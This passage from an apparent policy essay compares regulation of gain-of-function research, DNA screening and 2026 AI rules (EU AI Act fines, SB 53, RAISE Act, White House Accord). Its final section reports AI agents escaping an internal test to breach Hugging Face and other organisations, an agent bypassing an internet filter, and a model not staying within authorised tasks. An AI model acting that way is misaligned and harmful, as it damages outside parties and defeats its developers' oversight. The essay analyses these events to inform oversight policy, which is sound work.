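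The choice between insurance and a charge matters more for pandemics than for most accidents. Insurers could not pay for ten million deaths, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest capping the laboratory's liability. If the cap were $100 billion, the fair premium at the middle estimate would be about $1 million, or 1% of the expected harm. A public charge could cover all of the expected harm. It could also cover misuse, even though a court would struggle to connect an attack to a particular paper. However, scientists and politicians would have reasons to press the public body setting the charge for a number that suited them, whereas an insurer that set its price too low would lose money.

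Both approaches could discourage laboratories from reporting accidents that would raise their costs. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums after an accident, which protects honest reporting but reduces the reward for being careful. Research could also move to countries without a charge. Farquhar and colleagues think most scientists would rather stay at leading laboratories, and that top journals could require proof of insurance before publishing certain papers.

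### From a funding pause to a ban

The American government chose to control the funding of this research instead of pricing its risk. In October 2014 it paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It lifted the pause in 2017, began to review such projects case by case, and issued a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government wrote new rules.

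The U.S. government issued those rules in July 2026 as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, calls it the first explicit prohibition of such work. The policy bans research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct pathogen. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), earlier policy relied mainly on lists of pathogens, but the new rules can apply to any biological agent.

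Research that might produce one of these outcomes can receive federal money only after an independent board has reviewed it. If an experiment unexpectedly falls into the banned category, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise and report this can lose her funding and become ineligible for federal life science grants for up to five years.

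The government has therefore banned the most dangerous work and requires review of work that comes close to it. A hard limit makes sense here for the reasons Koh and Sanguanmoo give, since an escape is irreversible and a scientist whose work has gone well for years may be only weakly optimistic. No one can buy an exemption, although officials can request a faster review in an emergency or for national security.

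The scientist herself first judges whether her project is dangerous, which is a weakness. Her institution must certify her answer, and the funding agency checks it. The review board may also audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year, so a scientist who wrongly answers "no" has at least a 75% chance of not being audited. The duty to report unexpected results creates a similar problem, because an honest report could end her project, which gives her a reason not to look at those results too closely.

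The ban also applies only to federal money. An institution that receives federal life science funds must report potentially dangerous work paid for by others, but a company with no federal funding can continue such work. The policy only encourages the company to adopt similar oversight and warns that it could lose access to future grants and contracts. Extending the ban to everyone would require legislation. Purely computational research remains legal unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a government list. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will monitor the use of AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it.

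Scientists' disagreement about the policy parallels the two errors in drug approval. ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, warns that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's chief strategy officer says the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban and thinks case-by-case review of the grey areas is sensible because no list could anticipate every experiment. The dispute is mainly about how much useful knowledge these experiments produce that safer ones could not, and Gryphon's study didn't settle that.

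Much depends on how the agencies interpret "substantial risk". They have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to publish their guidance, though CIDRAP gives mid-November as the planned start. The 2025 suspension remains in force until they have issued the guidance and set up the reviews.

### Screening DNA orders

A government can also control access to the materials that dangerous research needs. Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from suppliers, who can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. These checks restrain people whom no funding rule would reach, including those who intend harm.

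Screening began as a voluntary practice, and competition discourages it. If screening costs a supplier 3% of its revenue, a rival that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver sooner. Even if suppliers with 90% of the market screen their orders, a terrorist can buy from one of the others, so the public gets far less than 90% of the protection. As in Koh and Sanguanmoo's race, the least careful company largely determines the danger. A supplier that screens loses some customers and is still exposed to a pandemic that a rival's sale makes possible.

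This may explain why suppliers have asked for regulation. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the policy's political momentum partly to industry support for binding rules and national security concerns in both parties. A common rule would stop careless suppliers from undercutting careful ones. It could also favour large suppliers that already have screening systems, and Hopkins lists regulatory capture as a risk.

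The federal government can begin by requiring the laboratories it funds to buy only from suppliers that screen. Suppose these laboratories provide 30% of a supplier's revenue, at a profit margin of 20%. Refusing to screen would then cost the supplier 6% of its revenue in lost profit, twice the cost of screening. But a supplier that gets only 5% of its revenue from these laboratories would lose just 1%, so it would still refuse, and a terrorist would look for such a supplier.

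American policy had this gap in 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* praises the screening system for federally funded science as workable but calls on Congress to cover everyone else. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would do so by directing the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The bill would also create a sandbox at the National Institute of Standards and Technology for testing biosecurity tools.

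A national law would still not, by itself, bind foreign suppliers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins thinks the United States could spread screening further by making it a condition of selling to American customers, since many foreign suppliers would rather comply than lose that market. This needs no treaty, but foreign suppliers that sell only in their own countries would have little reason to comply.

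### Which lessons apply to AI?

Clinical trials work because we can learn a lot about the next million patients from a few thousand. Some AI products can be tested the same way. A hospital could try a diagnostic system on 3,000 patients, count the errors and then decide whether to use it more widely. But 3,000 harmless conversations with a chatbot provide little evidence about how it would respond to the one user who wants help with a weapon, or what the system might do once it runs a company's computers. A drug also remains the same molecule after approval, whereas a developer may update an AI model every few weeks. AI models are also increasingly able to recognise that they are in a trial, which no drug can do.

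The rules that stop drug companies from selecting their evidence could be applied to AI more easily. An AI developer could register its safety tests, state in advance which results would make it stop, and let an outside committee see the data as they arrive. The duty to halt and report within 24 hours could apply to an AI laboratory that discovers an unexpected dangerous ability, though its staff would have the same reason as a biologist not to look too closely.

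Control over research grants would achieve much less in AI, because private investors pay for most of the advanced work. DNA screening is a better model, since AI developers also depend on a few suppliers, who provide chips and cloud computing. If every supplier had to check its customers, careful suppliers would not lose business to careless ones. But chip makers have no equivalent of the list of known pathogens that DNA companies can check orders against, and the same order of chips could train a medical system or a dangerous one.

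Regulators could in principle charge AI developers for expected harm, but the estimates needed to set the charge would be even more uncertain than those for an engineered virus, because there are fewer AI accidents to learn from. A charge large enough to end almost any university project might also barely slow a rich AI company.

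## What do the AI rules of 2026 do about the difference?

In December 2026, a company that sells advanced AI in Europe and America faces European fines, several state laws and a voluntary agreement with the White House. Most of these rules require the company to take certain precautions or disclose what it is doing. They do little to make it pay for the harm it causes, and they barely limit its gains or its speed of development. The table compares the main rules with the three sources of the preference wedge.

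| Rule | Unpaid harm | Concentrated gains | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fines on makers of general-purpose models | Punish a breach, but don't rise with the harm beyond a cap | No effect on a company that complies | Same precautions for all competitors, no limit on speed |
| EU power to have a model restricted or recalled | Can stop further harm in Europe | Can cut off European sales | No limit on work before release |
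| EU sandboxes | Leave the developer liable | No effect | No effect |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Require disclosure, with small penalties | No effect | No limit on speed |
| White House Accord | Provides for audits, without penalties | No effect | No limit on speed |

### What a capped fine can do

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. *Article 101* of the Act allows the European Commission to fine the maker of such a model if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The fine can be up to 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amount depends on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

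A company with $50 billion in sales therefore faces a fine of at most $1.5 billion, however much harm it causes. If a breach led to $100 billion of harm, the largest possible fine would equal 1.5% of it. A laboratory that has built a dangerous model but has a turnover below €500 million risks a fine of no more than €15 million.

The fine can still lead a company to take a precaution when liability does not. In the earlier example, a $0.5 billion precaution cuts the chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.2%. The table shows how much that precaution would save a company with $50 billion in sales and $10 billion in assets under different rules.

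| What the company faces | Expected saving from the precaution | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for all harm, if it could pay | $800 million | Yes |
| Liability for all harm, limited by its $10 billion in assets | $80 million | No |
| A $1.5 billion fine only if the accident happens | $12 million | No |
| A $1.5 billion fine for omitting the precaution, with an even chance of being caught | $750 million | Yes |

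A fine for breach works here because the regulator can impose it before anything goes wrong, while the company is still solvent. Nobody has to prove which model caused which loss. Even without liability, the company would take the precaution if its chance of being caught were above one in three.

Liability has other advantages over a fine. It gives the company a reason to look for precautions the regulator doesn't know about, and it compensates victims. It also makes the company pay for the $0.2 billion of expected harm that remains after it takes the precaution. A company that follows the rules pays no fine for that harm.

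The cap also limits which precautions a fine can enforce. If a precaution cost $2 billion, the company would rather pay the maximum fine of $1.5 billion, even if it were certain to be caught and the precaution would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. Similarly, if breaking a rule let the company launch early and earn an extra $5 billion, it could pay the maximum fine and keep $3.5 billion. Once a breach is serious enough to bring the maximum fine, making it worse doesn't increase the fine, just as further harm doesn't increase the losses of a company that is already bankrupt.

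The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, may make it harder for companies to treat the fine as the price of breaking the rules. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can now inspect a company's premises, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalties for continued non-compliance. Because these penalties add up while a breach continues, they give the company a reason to end a breach that it might otherwise have paid for once.

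### Can Europe stop a dangerous model?

The European Commission also has a power that resembles a quantity limit. *Article 93* lets it request that a company restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request safeguards when its own evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, one large enough to affect the European Union as a whole.

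This is weaker than the hard limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's theory, which a company cannot pay to exceed. If a company refuses the request, Article 101 again allows a fine of up to 3% of turnover. A company might accept that fine to keep selling a very profitable model, though periodic penalties would make continued refusal more expensive. A recall also doesn't work for a model whose weights the company has published, because the company no longer controls it.

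The power covers the model's presence on the European market. A laboratory in California could keep a new model off that market for a year while using it to speed up its own research, and the Commission could do little about it during that time. An order to stop selling the model would come too late to address dangers that arise inside the laboratory.

To use these powers well, the Commission needs to learn about danger early. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Encouragingly, OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office as well as to the public. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the disclosure and contrasts it with recent assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. But the article's full title ends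 with "If We're Lucky", and a regulator can't base an adaptive limit on reports that it receives only by luck. Hugging Face had also noticed the attack and announced it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. A failure that stayed inside a laboratory would be a better test of the duty to report.

### Europe's sandboxes

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries. The current deadline is 2 August 2027, a year later than the original (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). Spain is furthest ahead. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reports that the Spanish sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems, and that the Spanish authority published guidelines on complying with the Act based on the experience. The AI Office may also set up a sandbox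 for the whole Union, with priority for smaller companies.

These schemes have little in common with Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive sandbox except the name. Theirs limits every developer, and the limit rises only when the regulator's own evidence improves. In a European sandbox, a company can choose to test a product under supervision and get advice on the rules. Developers with the most to hide, or in the greatest hurry, are the most likely to stay out.

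The terms of entry are sensible, however. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines, but it remains liable for damage to other people, so it still has a reason to stop if the test reveals problems.

Regulators could also learn from the sandboxes how to assess evidence about AI, a skill they will need if they ever set moving limits for the largest models. The twelve systems in Spain's sandbox are a start, but a regulator that has learned to assess a recruitment tool will not necessarily know how to assess a model that can break into computers.

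### Small fines for cheap duties

American states can act while Congress does not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York.

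A company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. A fine of that size could never make it buy the $0.5 billion precaution. But filing a report costs very little, so even a small fine can be enough to make a company file, especially if refusing would mean a public dispute with the attorney general. A small fine may not be enough when an honest report would cost the company far more, for example by delaying a launch worth billions.

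Disclosure can help the other remedies work. A victim who learns about an earlier incident has better evidence for a lawsuit, and an insurer who learns about it can charge a careless developer more. California also passed laws on audits in 2026, and audits could help in the same way if the results reach people outside the company. Neither disclosure nor audits limit how far or how fast a careful, honest developer may go.

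### When weak rules make products less safe

Rules on AI can fall on the company that builds a general-purpose model (the provider) or on a company that adapts it for a particular use, such as a hospital software firm (the deployer). *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule on deployers alone can make the final product less safe than it would be with no rule. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

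In Laufer and colleagues' simplest model, the provider first gives the AI system some level of safety, and the deployer can then add more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds, so splitting the work is cheaper than leaving it all to one of them. The table assumes that each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the companies share equally. It follows from the paper's formulas, and the 0.49 minimum and the pair of minimums in the last row come from the paper's examples.

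| Rule | Safety added by provider | Safety added by deployer | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Final product must reach 0.49 (deployer's duty) | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider's model must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| Provider's model must reach 0.5 and final product 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

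Without a rule, the provider works on safety because a safer product earns it more. Once the deployer has a legal duty to reach 0.49, the provider can do nothing and still count on a product almost as safe as before. It loses a little revenue and saves its whole cost. The deployer does all the work for almost no profit, but goes ahead because that is still slightly better than dropping the product.

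If the companies split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule. At 0.38, it would be nearly a quarter less safe. A minimum above 0.5 can't backfire, because it requires more safety than the companies would have provided without it. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this model, some weak rule on deployers will backfire however the companies share the revenue, unless one of them takes it all. The range of harmful rules is wider when the provider takes a larger share, which is worrying if a few powerful laboratories supply thousands of small deployers.

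Rules on both companies can leave both better off. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. They could not achieve this through a promise, because once the provider had done its part, the deployer would earn more by cutting back. A legal minimum makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

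American rules are close to the case that backfires. According to PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*, states have mostly regulated uses of AI such as hiring, health care and insurance, while federal policymakers have focused more on the developers of advanced models. The federal approach relies on voluntary promises, so deployers carry many of the binding duties. California and New York have laws that bind large developers, but these mostly require disclosure, and a developer can publish a safety plan without making its models much safer.

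The EU regulates both groups, though not yet fully. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, which cover many of the sensitive uses. The delay would be more dangerous if it applied to the duties on providers instead. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain about a provider's breaches through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but a small firm may hesitate to complain about the only supplier it can use.

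Laufer and colleagues' result depends on the assumption that a deployer can do the provider's safety work. This is reasonable for bad medical advice, which a hospital software firm can filter out, but much less so for a model that escapes its developer's control. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any deployer was involved, so even strict rules on deployers could not have prevented it. Laufer and colleagues' model also leaves out uncertainty and catastrophe, so it can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be in practice. Still, their result gives regulators good reason to ask what providers will stop doing when deployers have to do more.

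### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia. Under the agreement, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor assess it independently, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results.

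The Accord is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm interprets it as a move towards self-policing and away from the voluntary scheme the president ordered in June, under which the government could examine advanced models before release. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of 4 December in the Jerusalem Post, says the companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then.

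Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race between laboratories, because it lets each choose its own speed and leaves the rewards for arriving early in place. According to the Accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That would make the steps compulsory, but each company could still go as fast as it liked.

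In Gan's model, audits can reduce danger by increasing the amount of safety work or making it more productive, but the laboratories respond by speeding up. If audits made safety research 25% more productive and the laboratories kept to their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But because each month of haste would be less dangerous, the laboratories would raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the probability would settle at 66%. If safety research became twice as productive, the probability would fall to 44%, compared with 32% at the old speed. In the cases Gan calculates, the added speed cancels between a quarter and a third of the improvement.

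Most of the improvement remains, though, so this isn't a reason to do without audits. The figures come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan's model doesn't include the auditing itself, so it can't show whether real audits would raise productivity by 25%, by 1% or not at all. Much will depend on who the auditors are. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord provides no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing, so a company may be able to choose the auditor and tests that suit it best.

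Audits might also have effects that Gan's model leaves out. If they established what a careful laboratory normally does, courts could use that as a standard of due care, which negligence law currently lacks for advanced AI. A careless company would then be more likely to lose a lawsuit, so it would take a larger share of the harm into account. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on safety standards, which would help establish what counts as due care.

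Auditors could also make the European fine more effective. In the earlier example, a company with a one in ten chance of being caught expects to pay $150 million on average, so it skips the $500 million precaution. If auditors raised that chance to one in two, it would expect to pay $750 million and would take the precaution. But the Accord's auditors report to the company's board, so the Commission would have to ask for their findings or carry out its own evaluation.

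Finally, audits could help rivals trust one another. Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms can hold back together only if neither can gain a large lead in secret. An auditor who confirmed each company's progress would shorten the time a lead could stay hidden, without publishing technical secrets. The Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so for now it gives rivals little of this reassurance. An agreement on the pace of research would also raise competition law questions. Gan notes that American guidance judges joint work on standards by its effects. He distinguishes agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting agreements on pace would be harmless.

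### What happened when developers got bad news

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in response to evidence of danger. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The pauses came after this disclosure. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's, which were in August, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's. In the table, "reinforcement learning" means training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

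| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Release of GPT-6 Astra began on 3 September |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run went ahead |
| Anthropic | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks | Release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
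| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | From late September, until it was confident of having better safeguards | It shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

Anthropic also halted its external cybersecurity evaluations. The companies chose all these pauses themselves, and most of their business continued. Neither withdrew a leading model already on sale.

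The theory of weak optimism predicts that developers will stop after bad news, so stopping then doesn't show that they are more careful than the theory suggests. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's worst case, harm occurs because warnings arrive too late. A developer's behavior would count against the theory only if the developer found danger before it did harm, or stopped on evidence that a bold developer would ignore.

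Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's breaches went back to April, and it disclosed them at the end of July. Both developers became cautious after outsiders had been harmed. OpenAI's monitoring also caught the attack later than Hugging Face's did. If a failure had done its worst damage in the first few days, the developer would have had no time to pause.

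September gives more reason for hope. OpenAI paused training of its top models after an agent in training got past a filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This was far less serious than a break-in, yet OpenAI's response was much broader than in August. The company also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of a test rather than an accident. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks.

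Outside pressure could also explain the pauses. The Associated Press connected the September pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites, and a senator had already opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. A company may become careful because it has learned that its models are dangerous or that another accident would hurt the company. If it was the second, the pauses are evidence that outside pressure works, but they are little evidence of how the company would behave without it.

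The length of a pause can reveal more than the fact that it happened. In the running example, a developer with γ = 1.4 goes as far as level 2.75 when it is 90% sure that the technology is safe. Suppose bad news at that level reduces its confidence to 80%, so it stops, and each week of repairs and clean tests then multiplies the odds of safety by 1.5. After two weeks, the developer is 90% sure again and ready to continue. A society with γ = 2 would need to be 99.6% sure before going further, and would wait about ten weeks.

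The weekly rate is invented, so the match with OpenAI's two-week pause is a coincidence. But the example shows that a bold developer and a cautious one can both respond sensibly to bad news and still disagree about when to start again. To judge the August pause, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI learned in those two weeks and how sure it was when it resumed.

A laboratory in a race also loses little from a short pause. In Gan's model, each month of delay reduces a laboratory's expected payoff by about 2.75%, so two weeks would reduce it by a little over 1% and ten weeks by about 6%. The pauses of 2026 therefore show that laboratories can pause briefly despite competition, but not that they would wait as long as society wanted. No rule in force required OpenAI or Anthropic to satisfy a regulator before resuming, so the companies that were losing from the delay also decided when it should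 end.
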